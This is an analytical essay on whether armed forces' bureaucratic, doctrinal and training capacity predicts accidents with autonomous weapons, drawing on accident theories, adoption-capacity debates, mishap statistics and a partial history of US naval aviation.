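# Organizational capacity and the safe military adoption of autonomous systems

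## What organizational capacity means and how it could predict accidents

Organizational capacity is an armed force's ability to change its bureaucracy, doctrine and training to use a new system as intended. Some scholars and officials hold that how safely a force can use autonomous weapons depends more on this ability than on the quality of the machines. On their view, two armies could buy the same drone and have very different accident records, and an observer could predict which army would do worse by examining their test offices, manuals and training grounds beforehand.

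The question matters now because the United States is trying to adopt such systems quickly. In January 2026 the Pentagon directed the military to become an "AI-first" fighting force, according to Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026). On September 30 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the spread of drones and robots through all the services. He said the military needed institutional knowledge and career paths for the people who would run these systems, according to Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The target for a first working version of the command is October 1, 2027, according to a memo described in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), but Congress must pass a law to create a command of this type.

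### Which weapons count as autonomous

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most commonly cited definition, but adds that no definition is universally accepted and that autonomy comes in degrees.

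The definitions given here are those of January 2023, and the directive's wording may have changed since or may change soon. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on June 5, 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. It is uncertain whether the Pentagon met the deadline, which passed in early September.

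Some autonomous weapons have a human supervisor. For example, a ship's defensive gun may select and fire at incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches, ready to stop it. The Pentagon calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. It counts as autonomous because it can fire without the sailor's approval.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. Many homing missiles are semi-autonomous because the operator picks the target, such as a tank, and the missile then steers itself to it. Under the directive, a specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not tanks in general. The term "remotely operated aircraft" means only that the pilot flies the aircraft from the ground. Its missiles may be semi-autonomous or may need guiding by hand.

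Decision-support systems are programs that sort intelligence, suggest targets or show a commander what is happening on the battlefield. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover a stand-alone decision-support program, even if a commander orders a strike based on the program's output. In *Defining Autonomy*, the Washington think tank CSIS proposed that the Pentagon instead treat the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

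Unless an exemption applies, the Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to stay "in the loop", though people often think it does. CSIS pointed this out about the original version in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, and the 2023 revision added neither.

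The same weapon can count as autonomous in one force and semi-autonomous in another, depending on how each force uses it. The arms maker Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself, yet its operators reportedly make the final decision on every attack, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Under that rule the drone is semi-autonomous, but if another force bought it and dropped the rule, that force would own an autonomous weapon. Anyone comparing accidents between forces therefore has to know their rules of use as well as the drone's model. Otherwise they could mistake the effect of a policy for a lack of competence.

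### Three kinds of capacity and how to measure them

Bureaucratic capacity lies in the offices that test, review, buy and repair a system. An outsider can count the test staff or look at their budget. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut funds by two-thirds for its operational test office, which runs or checks trials by ordinary users in realistic conditions.

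Doctrinal capacity is the ability to work out how and when to use a system, and to write it down. Possible measures are whether written procedures exist when the weapon reaches its first unit, how old they are, and whether they specify when an operator should switch it off. One can measure training capacity by the hours a unit has spent with the system, preferably under jamming and in bad weather, or by the share of operators who hold a current certificate.

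Pentagon policy already treats all three as important. Before a system is fielded, reviewing officials must verify that testing was realistic, that adequate doctrine and training are available, and that crews and commanders use both to understand the limits of the system's autonomy.

Capacity is the ability to change, so it is poorly measured by counts of staff or manuals, which show only what a force has already built, perhaps for another purpose. An air force may employ a thousand testers who know crewed jets thoroughly but have never examined software that learns from data. A closer measure would be the number of weeks between the discovery of a fault and the day every crew has practiced the revised procedure, but few forces publish such figures.

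### Accident, misuse and loss of control

An accident is unintended harm from a system that people were trying to use properly. Misuse is the deliberate use of a system against the rules or for an unapproved purpose. In a loss of control, a system acts in a way its operators did not intend and cannot stop or correct in time.

Suppose a force has approved a drone to attack enemy radars inside a marked zone for 30 minutes at a time. If the crew follow every procedure and the drone hits an airport's weather radar, that is an accident. If a commander knowingly sends it over a city outside the zone, that is misuse. If in the 31st minute the drone does not respond to the order to return and keeps searching, its operators have lost control of it, even if it never finds a target. If it then hits the weather radar, the event is also an accident, but a tally of incidents must count it only once.

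Official terms do not match these distinctions exactly. The Pentagon uses "unintended engagement" to mean force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. This includes many accidents, but not a drone crashing on its own launch crew. The White House's memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and loss of control is roughly the absence of that ability.

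Incidents caused by an enemy still count as accidents under the definition above, since the people operating the system were trying to use it properly. The directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, along with human error and faulty code. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a foreign adversary might deliberately cause incidents by manipulating "hastily fielded systems".

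Capacity probably does not affect all of these in the same way. More practice with the controls should prevent some accidents, but it does little to stop a commander who has decided to break the rules, and a well-trained unit can misuse a weapon more effectively than a poorly trained one.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Writers on this subject tend to conflate the claim that capacity limits how much a force adopts with the claim that it limits how safely the force adopts. Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory is about which states adopt a military innovation and how fast. Most of Steckler's study is also about the amount and pace of adoption. Drawing on interviews and his own service as an Army aviation officer, he identifies eight bottlenecks that slow the spread of AI through the US military, including entrenched habits and slow procedures. In a separate recommendation,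 he warns that severely cutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could endanger soldiers' lives. The warning is plausible, but evidence that bureaucracy slows adoption does not support it.

The two statements can even have opposite implications. A force too disorganized to field any autonomous weapons will have no accidents with them. A test office that holds a weapon back for a year slows adoption but may also prevent deaths. In its memorandum, the White House blames "undue bureaucracy" for slow adoption in the past, and Steckler expects that a total war with an equal opponent would remove most of the barriers, partly by speeding up reviews. Adoption would then rise, but one of the safeguards against accidents would be weaker. The effect of a reform on accidents therefore depends partly on which parts of the bureaucracy it removes.

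### What it takes to predict

Investigators can nearly always find a gap in somebody's training after a crash, because every unit has gaps. Finding one is therefore not enough to show that capacity predicts accidents. To show that, a study must compare forces that differ in capacity, using measurements made before the accidents happened. It must also account for how much each force used the system and have some way to rule out other causes.

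Four rival explanations for accidents are common: the technology was defective, the acquisition process delivered the wrong product, the pace of operations exhausted the crews, or leaders knowingly chose speed over safety. These are hard to separate from a lack of capacity. A weak test office, for example, is both a gap in bureaucratic capacity and a flaw in acquisition. The directive lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior reviews when there is urgent military need, so a force with excellent reviewers can still bypass them, and an accident that followed would be the result of a choice. A budget cut is also a choice, but by the following year it has become a lack of capacity. If an analyst counts every human failing as a lack of capacity, no accident could contradict the theory.

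Exposure is simpler, at least on paper. Suppose force A has 2 accidents in 100,000 flight hours and force B has 1 accident in 10,000. B has had fewer accidents. The mishap rate, which is accidents divided by exposure and usually stated per 100,000 flight hours, tells a different story:

- Force A: 2 ÷ 100,000 × 100,000 = 2 per 100,000 hours
- Force B: 1 ÷ 10,000 × 100,000 = 10 per 100,000 hours

B had half as many accidents as the other force, but its accident rate was five times as high. With numbers this small, luck could easily explain the difference. If the two forces were equally safe, each of the three accidents had a 1 in 11 chance of being B's, because B flew 10,000 of the 110,000 hours. The chance that B had at least one of them is 1 − (10/11)³, or about 25 percent. If both forces had flown ten times as many hours at the same accident rates, B would have had 10 accidents and the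 other force 20. The chance of equally safe forces producing so large a share for B would be about 1 in 5,000. Serious accidents with autonomous weapons are rare enough that most comparisons will more closely resemble the three-accident case.

Mishap rates can differ between military services for reasons other than organizational capacity. The US military's most serious class, the Class A mishap, is a noncombat accident that causes a death, a permanent total disability or damage above a set sum, which was $1 million in 2006. That year the Air Force had 0.90 Class A flight mishaps per 100,000 hours, the Army 1.53, the Navy 1.55 and the Marine Corps 1.90, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward Zero Mishaps* (2006). The other services fly far more helicopters and some of them operate from ships, which the magazine gives as reasons for their higher rates. The rates therefore don't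 show that the Marines were half as competent as the Air Force. A fair comparison would match similar aircraft doing similar work.

The same article describes a case that could be direct evidence that organizational capacity affects accidents. Air Force Special Operations Command had six mishaps in fiscal 2005. Its commander brought in the Air Force's safety center to assess the command's culture and adopted all of the center's recommendations, and in 2006 the command had no mishaps. The Air Force's safety chief, Major General Stanley Gorenc, credited the commander's leadership. That may be the explanation, but bad years are often followed by better ones regardless of what anyone does. Telling the two explanations apart would require a comparison with a similar command that had an equally bad year and changed nothing.

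### Why capable forces can look dangerous

The most awkward problem is that capacity affects the numbers as well as the accidents. A capable force fields more systems, so it has more chances to go wrong. It also employs people to investigate and record what went wrong. Two more invented forces show the effect, C with high capacity and D with low:

| | Force C | Force D |
|---|---|---|
| Flight hours | 500,000 | 100,000 |
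| Accidents that happened | 10 | 5 |
| True rate per 100,000 hours | 2 | 5 |
| Accidents reported | 9 | 1 |
| Reported rate per 100,000 hours | 1.8 | 1 |

Force C reports nine times as many accidents as force D. Dividing by flight hours shrinks the gap to less than two to one, but C still looks more dangerous even though it is much safer, because correcting for exposure doesn't account for unreported accidents.

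One remedy is to count only events that are hard to hide, such as deaths and destroyed aircraft, which is much of the appeal of the Class A category. But the category suits autonomous weapons badly. It excludes combat, where a weapon is most likely to attack the wrong target, and a cheap drone can crash repeatedly without causing a Class A mishap if nobody is hurt. Flight hours are also a poor measure for an air-defense battery that stands armed for months and fires for a few seconds, or for an attack drone that flies once and is not meant to return. Launches, engagements or hours in autonomous mode would be better measures, if forces released those figures.

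After the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through its senior review, as DefenseScoop reported in *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outside researchers therefore lack even a list of the systems whose accidents they should count. The draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses would be especially useful because they happen more often than accidents, and chance affects larger counts less. They are also the easiest events to leave out of a log, so a careful force that recorded them would look worse than a careless one that didn't, unless somebody checked how complete each force's reports were.

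## Theories of military adoption and of accidents

The claim that an armed force's organization limits how safely it can use autonomous weapons draws on the work of two groups of scholars who set out to answer different questions. Scholars of military innovation study why some forces adopt a new way of fighting and others do not, and scholars of accidents study why hazardous technology fails, sometimes even when the people using it are careful.

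### Adoption-capacity theory

The political scientist Michael Horowitz published adoption-capacity theory in a 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*. The theory covers major military innovations, meaning changes in how forces fight and not just new machines. The process begins when somebody's use of an innovation shows the world what it can do. Horowitz calls this the demonstration point, and for the atomic bomb it was Hiroshima, according to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*. Other states must then respond by adopting the innovation, looking for a way to counter it, allying with a state that has it, or staying neutral.

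How a state responds to a military innovation depends on two demands that come with it. The first is financial intensity, the money and other resources the state has to raise. This depends mostly on the price of each unit, and is lower when the technology also has civilian buyers. The second demand is for organizational capital, an organization's readiness to change how it recruits, trains and operates. A state that can meet both demands should adopt successfully. One that has the money but lacks the organizational capital may buy the hardware and never put it into practice. Albert Chavez noted this difference between trying to adopt and succeeding in his review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*.

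Outsiders cannot observe organizational capital directly, so Horowitz relies on three indicators. The first is how broadly a force conceives its job, which he judges from internal documents. A force that confuses its purpose with a favorite method will struggle to change. Horowitz's example, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), is the US Army in Vietnam, whose commitment to overwhelming firepower made counterinsurgency harder to learn. The second indicator is how much a force experiments, which he judges from budgets. The third is its organizational age, counted from the last change of regime or the last major war the state lost. Older organizations have less organizational capital because they accumulate people who can veto a change and officers whose standing rests on the old skills.

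The greater an innovation's financial or organizational demands, the more slowly it should spread and the fewer states should attempt it. Expensive innovations favor states that are already powerful, while cheap ones threaten them. If the organizational demands are high, the first state to adopt should keep its lead for longer. Horowitz chose cases to cover the combinations. Aircraft carriers demand a lot of both money and organization, nuclear weapons demand mostly money, suicide bombing demands mostly organization, and battleships demand a moderate amount of both.

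Suicide bombing comes close to isolating the effect of organization on adoption, because practically any group could afford it. One bomb cost about $150, by an estimate that Horowitz cites. Yet the Palestine Liberation Organization, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, all leading groups before the tactic's modern debut in the early 1980s, did not adopt it in the short and medium term. Hezbollah used it in 1982, the year Horowitz gives for the group's start. In his statistical analysis of terrorist groups from 1968 to 2006, very young religious groups were likely to adopt the tactic, and the probability fell sharply as they aged.

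### Horowitz on artificial intelligence

Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He had to adapt it because he regarded AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and no military had yet used AI in a way he considered a military innovation. He asked how AI might change the character of war, how militaries might use it, how their own bureaucracies might hinder them, and how it would spread.

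The spread of autonomous systems depends on their cost and on whether the technology has commercial or military origins. Training an advanced algorithm takes a lot of computing hardware, but the finished algorithm is software, which runs on far less and is easier to copy. If the useful military applications resemble commercial products, many countries will have them soon and no lead will last. But some applications, such as a program that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, may have no civilian counterpart. In that case, the leading militaries would pull further ahead, and a great power that failed to reorganize would lose more.

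Two American programs illustrate the bureaucratic part. Project Maven, which used image recognition to sort through drone video, was relatively easy to adopt because it threatened no high-status job. The X-47B, a prototype drone, could take off from and land on a carrier autonomously, but the Navy passed over an armed aircraft based on it and instead funded a refueling drone that supports crewed jets. Horowitz sees bureaucratic resistance in that choice. He also notes that an autonomous version of the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted drone, would look the same from outside because only the software would differ. Counting aircraft is therefore a poor way to measure how much a force has had to change.

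### The dispute over measurement

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2014), in *The spread of military innovations*, reanalyzed the suicide-bombing case and found that it did not support the theory once they had corrected for problems in the research design. Horowitz published a reply in January 2015, and Gilli and Gilli (2015) quoted and answered it point by point in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*.

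Gilli and Gilli first challenged the use of age to measure a group's rigidity. Horowitz had borrowed the idea of disruptive innovation from the business scholar Clayton Christensen, whose research concerned the troubles of large firms rather than old ones, so they measured rigidity by number of members instead. They found that size had either no effect on adoption or a positive one, whereas the theory implies a negative one. Horowitz replied that he had drawn on a wider management literature, in which Christensen was not central, and that size was the wrong test. He also objected that their size bands were too coarse, since one ran from 100 members to 1,000. Gilli and Gilli accepted that the cut-off points could affect the results, but they cited a footnote in his 2010 article saying that size might reduce adoption and that the data to test this were lacking.

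Horowitz's calculation of age was a more serious problem. He subtracted each group's founding year from 2006, even if the group had disbanded long before, so a group that existed only in 1983 received an age of 23. Of the 41 groups in his data that adopted suicide bombing, 18 had formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and some may have formed to use the tactic. Horowitz answered that the theory's core prediction was about whether a group began before or after the tactic's debut. He also ran new tests that accounted for when groups stopped operating. Gilli and Gilli still objected that a group that starts later has also seen more attacks that it can imitate. Their argument is stronger, because a founding date cannot separate the effect of a group's flexibility from the effect of its exposure to earlier attacks.

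Their last objection matters most for autonomous weapons. Horowitz had assumed that every terrorist group had an interest in suicide bombing, so he counted each group that never used it as incapable. Gilli and Gilli added a measure of incentive, the number of armored vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army, reasoning that a well-armored enemy is hard to hurt by ordinary means. With that included, Horowitz's age variable was no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine models. Horowitz objected that bombers mostly attack stationary targets, for which the number of armored vehicles is a poor measure of incentive. The measure is rough, but Horowitz's assumption does confuse will with ability. The same problem would arise in a study of drones, because an army without autonomous weapons may not want them.

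Organization may still matter, and Gilli and Gilli believe that organizational obstacles have slowed the spread of drone warfare. They disagree with Horowitz about how to measure organizational capital, which is also the main objection of a reviewer in the Yale Review of International Studies. The reviewer argues that old organizations may have survived because they adapt well, and that a loose definition invites circular reasoning, in which a state is said to have the capital to adopt because it adopted. Horowitz had himself warned of this circularity and called for measures from before the innovation appears. His age indicator is also weak for studying accidents, because if age is counted from a change of regime or a lost war, every unit in a country's forces gets the same score.

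### From adoption to safe adoption

Adoption-capacity theory contains no prediction about accidents. When Horowitz discussed image recognition in his 2018 article, he explicitly set aside accidents and hacking. He wrote that militaries would need trained people to check the quality and reliability of AI, but he meant this as a difficulty in adopting AI well.

The two subjects could be connected by a further premise that forces lacking organizational capital will use the weapon anyway and have accidents as a result. Neither part is obvious, since a disorganized force may leave its new drones in a warehouse. Unprepared forces are more likely to use a weapon that is cheap and based on commercial technology. Most unprepared navies cannot afford an aircraft carrier, but almost any army can buy small drones. If the premise holds, the risk of accidents should be greatest with systems that are easy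 to buy but hard to use well.

Organizational capital also may not make a force careful. Horowitz's indicators give higher scores to young organizations that define their job broadly and are willing to experiment. A new drone unit of volunteers could score well on all of them and still have no experienced instructors and no habit of reporting near misses. Long experience lowers a force's score, but some accident theorists consider it one of the best protections against accidents. The same experience could make a force slow to adopt a weapon but safe when using it. Researchers therefore cannot use an index of adoption capacity to measure safety.

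### Normal accident theory

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts of a system to affect each other in ways nobody planned or expected, as *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* explains. In such a system, no single operator can immediately foresee an action's consequences, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019). Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people cannot easily stop the process.

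An accident of this kind starts with two or more failures, each perhaps trivial, that interact in an unexpected way. The operators misunderstand what they are seeing, and because the system is tightly coupled, the problem spreads through the rest of it before they can work out what is wrong. Suppose two air-defense batteries share their radar tracks, and a software update changes how one of them labels an uncertain object. Even though each battery passes its own tests, the two together may identify a stray echo as a confirmed missile, and the crews have only seconds to notice.

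Perrow doubted that better organization could remove the danger. Tight coupling requires central control, because a small fault can spread before anyone has time to discuss it, but complexity requires decisions by the people on the spot, who understand the equipment. An organization cannot fully do both. Safety devices may not help either, since they add parts that can interact, and typical precautions may help create new kinds of accident, according to Princeton University Press's summary of *Normal Accidents*. The remaining options are to simplify the system, loosen its coupling or abandon it, as Perrow wanted to do with some nuclear plants.

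Perrow's normal accident theory leaves more room for training to prevent accidents than its reputation suggests. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*, he reserved the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tried very hard to be safe, which excluded both Chernobyl and Fukushima. If an autonomous weapon hit the wrong target because its crew never learned the controls, that would not be a normal accident either, and a more capable force could have prevented it. The theory is hard to apply because complexity and coupling have no agreed scale, so it is tempting to call a system complex after it has failed.

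### High-reliability organizations

In 1984 the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin, all at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organizations that did hazardous work every day and had few accidents. They looked at nuclear power stations, electricity networks, air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. According to *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), the prevailing view was that most such organizations would eventually fail spectacularly.

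Their explanation for the good records also addresses Perrow's dilemma about authority. A high-reliability organization can centralize decisions in some situations and leave them to experienced people on the scene in others. Rochlin and colleagues had expected a steep hierarchy and strict adherence to procedure on the carriers, but found that daily work was flexible. Such organizations also train constantly and study their failures. They trust expertise over rank, and even let an experienced operator bypass a procedure that does not fit the situation.

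This theory supports the claim about organizational capacity more than the other accident theories do, since it implies that two forces with the same weapon could have very different accident records. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defense analyst Paul Scharre notes that the Soviet and Russian submarine force has had a much higher accident rate than the American one, and he attributes the low American rate to rigorous procedures. But the two navies also used different submarines, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the crews from that of the equipment.

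The Berkeley group chose organizations because they had few accidents. Without similar organizations that had many accidents for comparison, it is hard to know which habits prevented them. *Organizing for Reliability* also points out that the units the group studied were parts of larger organizations and did not necessarily represent the whole. A carrier's flight deck can run superbly while the ship's supply or navigation departments do not. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding writes in *Machine Failing* that much of the military research covered noncombat flying, where commanders could protect safety from competing goals.

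Reliability can also disappear quickly. In 2001 the American submarine Greeneville surfaced into a Japanese fishing vessel. The sonar operator and a technician had not questioned their captain's actions, although their jobs required it. An Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation article (APSF 2003) described the crew as going from high to low reliability within hours. If that is right, an inspection may be a poor guide to how a unit will behave two months later.

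### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the predictions of Perrow and the high-reliability school in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. He chose a case that should have favored the high-reliability school, because the military had strong reasons to avoid an accidental nuclear war, plenty of money for backup systems, and strict discipline. No such war had happened, so Sagan searched the records for occasions when the safeguards had come close to failing.

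He found many. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba. Its operators had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, the site of an important early-warning radar. The bomber was monitoring the station so that commanders would know whether a loss of contact meant an attack. If it had crashed into the station and a bomb had gone off, commanders could have mistaken the accident for an attack. The precaution had created a new way for disaster to happen, much as Perrow had warned.

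Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained the record better. He also added a political element, which is that units protect their reputations and so may hide an incident or blame an operator. The organization then learns the wrong lesson, which weakens learning from failure, one of the main supports of high reliability.

Sagan's evidence does not settle the argument, because pessimists can point to the near misses as failures and optimists can point out that someone caught each one in time. He also studied only one country's forces, so his book is stronger evidence that an unusually capable organization can come close to catastrophe than it is about whether a less capable one would do worse.

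### Practical drift

Perrow's theory and the high-reliability school are less useful for explaining how a sound organization becomes unsafe while nobody makes an obvious mistake. Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organizational scholar, studied such a case in *Friendly Fire* (2000). In April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people, even though a crewed radar plane was controlling the airspace and there were detailed written procedures to prevent such shootdowns.

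Snook's explanation is "practical drift", in which units slowly depart from written procedure. Planners write rules for a situation in which units depend closely on one another. In daily operations the units mostly work apart, and some of the rules seem pointless or get in the way. Each unit adjusts its habits to suit its own work, and the adjustments become normal because nothing bad happens. When the units suddenly do depend on one another, each assumes that the others are following the original rules, but none is. Over Iraq, the helicopter crews were using an identification code meant for flight outside the zone, and the fighter pilots expected a different one.

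Autonomous weapons would create many opportunities for drift. For example, a crew might be required to keep a defensive system in manual mode when friendly aircraft are near, but gradually start leaving it on automatic because manual mode produces constant alarms. Pilots who have read the written procedures would still believe they are safe. An inspector who checked only for up-to-date doctrine and valid certificates would rate the unit highly.

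Snook's theory complicates the high-reliability theory, which treats the freedom to depart from procedure as a strength. The two theories are compatible if departures are safe when everyone affected knows about them, which requires units to practice together. Because drift takes time, the danger Snook describes should grow during long quiet periods between joint exercises, and a unit's excellent record over such a period would be weak evidence of its safety.

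### Software development lifecycle theory

Most of these explanations concentrate on the people who operate a system after it arrives. Ding argues that explanations of software accidents should start earlier. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 percent of the decisions relevant to safety were made at the concept stage. Under his software development lifecycle theory, military software accidents begin in acquisition, when users have too little say in design.

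The usual procedure is the "waterfall" model. Officials fix the requirements, and a contractor then designs, builds, tests and delivers the software, in that order. The soldiers who will use it have little involvement until the final tests, when changing the basic concept is slow and expensive. Ding describes three ways this procedure can lead to accidents.

The first is a poor interface. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, tested an early control panel for the Patriot air-defense system and found it so sensitive that an insect could have changed the settings by landing on it. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Drones have also crashed because buttons for different settings looked too much alike.

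The second pathway is an undiscovered hazard. Designers who seldom meet users do not learn how those users will run the machine. During the Gulf War in 1991, a timing error made Patriot software track missiles less precisely the longer it ran without a restart. An Iraqi missile got through and killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Specialists already knew of the error and had written a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long.

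In the third pathway, a known hazard goes unfixed because users find and report it only when the design is so far along that correcting it would mean starting again. Established contractors have little reason to change the procurement procedure, since a more flexible one might lose them business, and many procurement officials have spent their careers working with it.

Ding sensibly proposes that the best evidence for his theory would be an accident caused by a known flaw that had not made the system more complex and that better training could not have fixed. He applies this standard to three American accidents and to one success, the planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift, which developers had built in short cycles with constant user feedback. But because American military software has typically been built with the waterfall model, investigators would find that model behind most accidents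 even if it were harmless, and behind most systems that never had an accident. A stronger test would compare accident rates across many systems built each way.

Ding's theory only partly competes with the capacity explanation, because bureaucratic capacity includes the offices that buy weapons. If those offices are at fault, the problem is still a lack of capacity, but one from some years earlier. Ding's theory is also compatible with the other accident theories, because poor acquisition can leave a force with a needlessly complex system and deprive even excellent operators of the information they need to work safely.

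### Competition and the choice to take risks

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre argues that military competition in AI does not meet the usual definition of an arms race, which requires abnormally fast growth in military spending. Belief in a race can still do harm, he argues, because it gives leaders a motive to rush. If they think a rival is about to field a new system, they may shorten the testing of their own, and the rival may do the same, leaving both sides with weapons that are more likely to fail. Competition in speed could also push each side to automate more decisions, until events move too fast for commanders to control.

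His clearest example of shortened testing is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The program's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. The Pentagon evidently knew which tests were needed, since it had planned them, so the fault was an unwillingness to wait rather than a lack of capacity.

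The example is good evidence that hurry leads programs to cut tests, but weaker evidence that international rivalry does, because the deadline concerned money and Scharre does not show that a foreign competitor had anything to do with it. He also describes pressures in the other direction, since commanders want weapons they can trust and military specifications often demand more robustness than commercial ones. However, armed forces are used to accidents, which caused nearly a third of all deaths among US service members from 2006 to 2020.

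A slow bureaucracy does not protect against haste, because a program can waste years in one stage and rush through the next. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from conception to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

Scharre also notes that pressure can distort an institution's view of a risk, so leaders may not realize how much safety they are giving up. Comparing programs within a single force would help to distinguish a decision to hurry from a lack of organizational capacity as the cause of accidents. If hurried programs have more accidents than unhurried ones run by the same offices and used by similar crews, the hurry is the more likely cause.

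### What the theories predict about four reforms

The theories predict different results if an armed force improves training, buys simpler systems, involves users earlier in design, or slows down fielding. They differ most over training. The high-reliability school expects a large benefit from it, while Ding expects a small one because the faults are already in the software. Slower fielding is the best check on the argument from competition, provided the force spends the extra time testing its systems. None of the theorists worked through all four reforms, so many of these predictions are inferred from the mechanisms in their theories.

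| Theory | Better training | Simpler systems | Earlier involvement of users | Slower fielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption-capacity theory | Easier adoption; fewer accidents only if the extra premise holds | Easier adoption, including by unprepared forces | Easier adoption if the system disrupts less | Later adoption; no prediction about accidents |
| Normal accident theory | Fewer ordinary errors; normal accidents continue | Fewer accidents, especially if coupling is looser too | Little change unless users get the system simplified | Little change, because the same system arrives later |
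| High-reliability theory | Far fewer accidents, if practice is constant and crews may use their judgment | Somewhat fewer accidents, though good crews can manage complexity | Somewhat fewer accidents, because designers hear from experts | Fewer accidents if crews practice in the meantime |
| Practical drift | A temporary improvement, unless units keep training together | Fewer accidents if units depend less on one another | Fewer accidents, because crews keep to rules that suit their work | Little change, because drift starts after fielding |
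| Software development lifecycle theory | A small improvement; design faults remain | Fewer accidents only if the design suits its users | Far fewer accidents | Little change if the design is already fixed |
| Argument from competition | A small improvement while leaders keep cutting tests | Fewer accidents, because shortened tests miss less | Fewer accidents only if leaders allow time for corrections | Far fewer accidents if the time goes to testing |

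## Aircraft carriers and naval jets: history with accident rates

The US Navy reorganized its training, manuals and safety offices in the 1950s and early 1960s, while replacing propeller planes with jets, and it counted its accidents throughout, so the change to jets is one of the better historical tests of whether organizational capacity affects safety. Scholars of military innovation more often discuss the adoption of aircraft carriers between the world wars, but that case mostly provides evidence about adoption rather than safety.

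### Carriers between the wars

The American, British and Japanese navies all had carriers at sea by the late 1920s, so money alone does not explain why they used them differently. One difference was who controlled the aircraft. Britain handed its naval aircraft to the new Royal Air Force in 1918, and the Royal Navy did not fully regain control until 1939. The US Navy kept its own aircraft and in 1921 set up a Bureau of Aeronautics to develop and buy them. Officers at the Naval War College tried out carrier tactics in war games, and the fleet tested them in large exercises. Crews on the Langley, the first American carrier, found by experiment that they could operate many more aircraft if they parked some on deck instead of taking each one below after it landed.

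Japan's navy also controlled its own aircraft, and in 1941 it combined its large carriers into a single striking force. It trained excellent pilots, but so few that it struggled to replace them after the losses of 1942.

All this fits adoption-capacity theory, but the three navies also expected different wars. The Americans and Japanese planned to fight across the Pacific, often far from any airfield. The British expected attacks by land-based bombers and in the late 1930s began building carriers with armored decks, which held fewer aircraft. The navies also could not easily copy each other. *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011) describes the American and British navies as competitors that hid their advances from one another until the winter of 1940–41.

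The US Navy adopted carriers successfully but still had a very high accident rate at the end of the Second World War. Rubel (2010) judges in *The U.S. Navy's Transition to Jets* that the Navy ended the war with the world's best propeller aircraft. Yet in 1945 it had 13,201 serious noncombat mishaps, a rate of 83.3 per 100,000 flight hours, according to Naval Safety Command's *The History of the School of Aviation Safety*. Those mishaps destroyed 6,497 aircraft.

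### The cost of the first jets

The Navy's first operational jet arrived in 1947. Jets flew and landed faster than propeller planes and burned far more fuel. Robert Dunn, a retired vice admiral who once commanded the Naval Safety Center, explains in *Six Amazing Years* (2011) that jet engines also responded slowly to the throttle, which left pilots less time to correct a bad approach.

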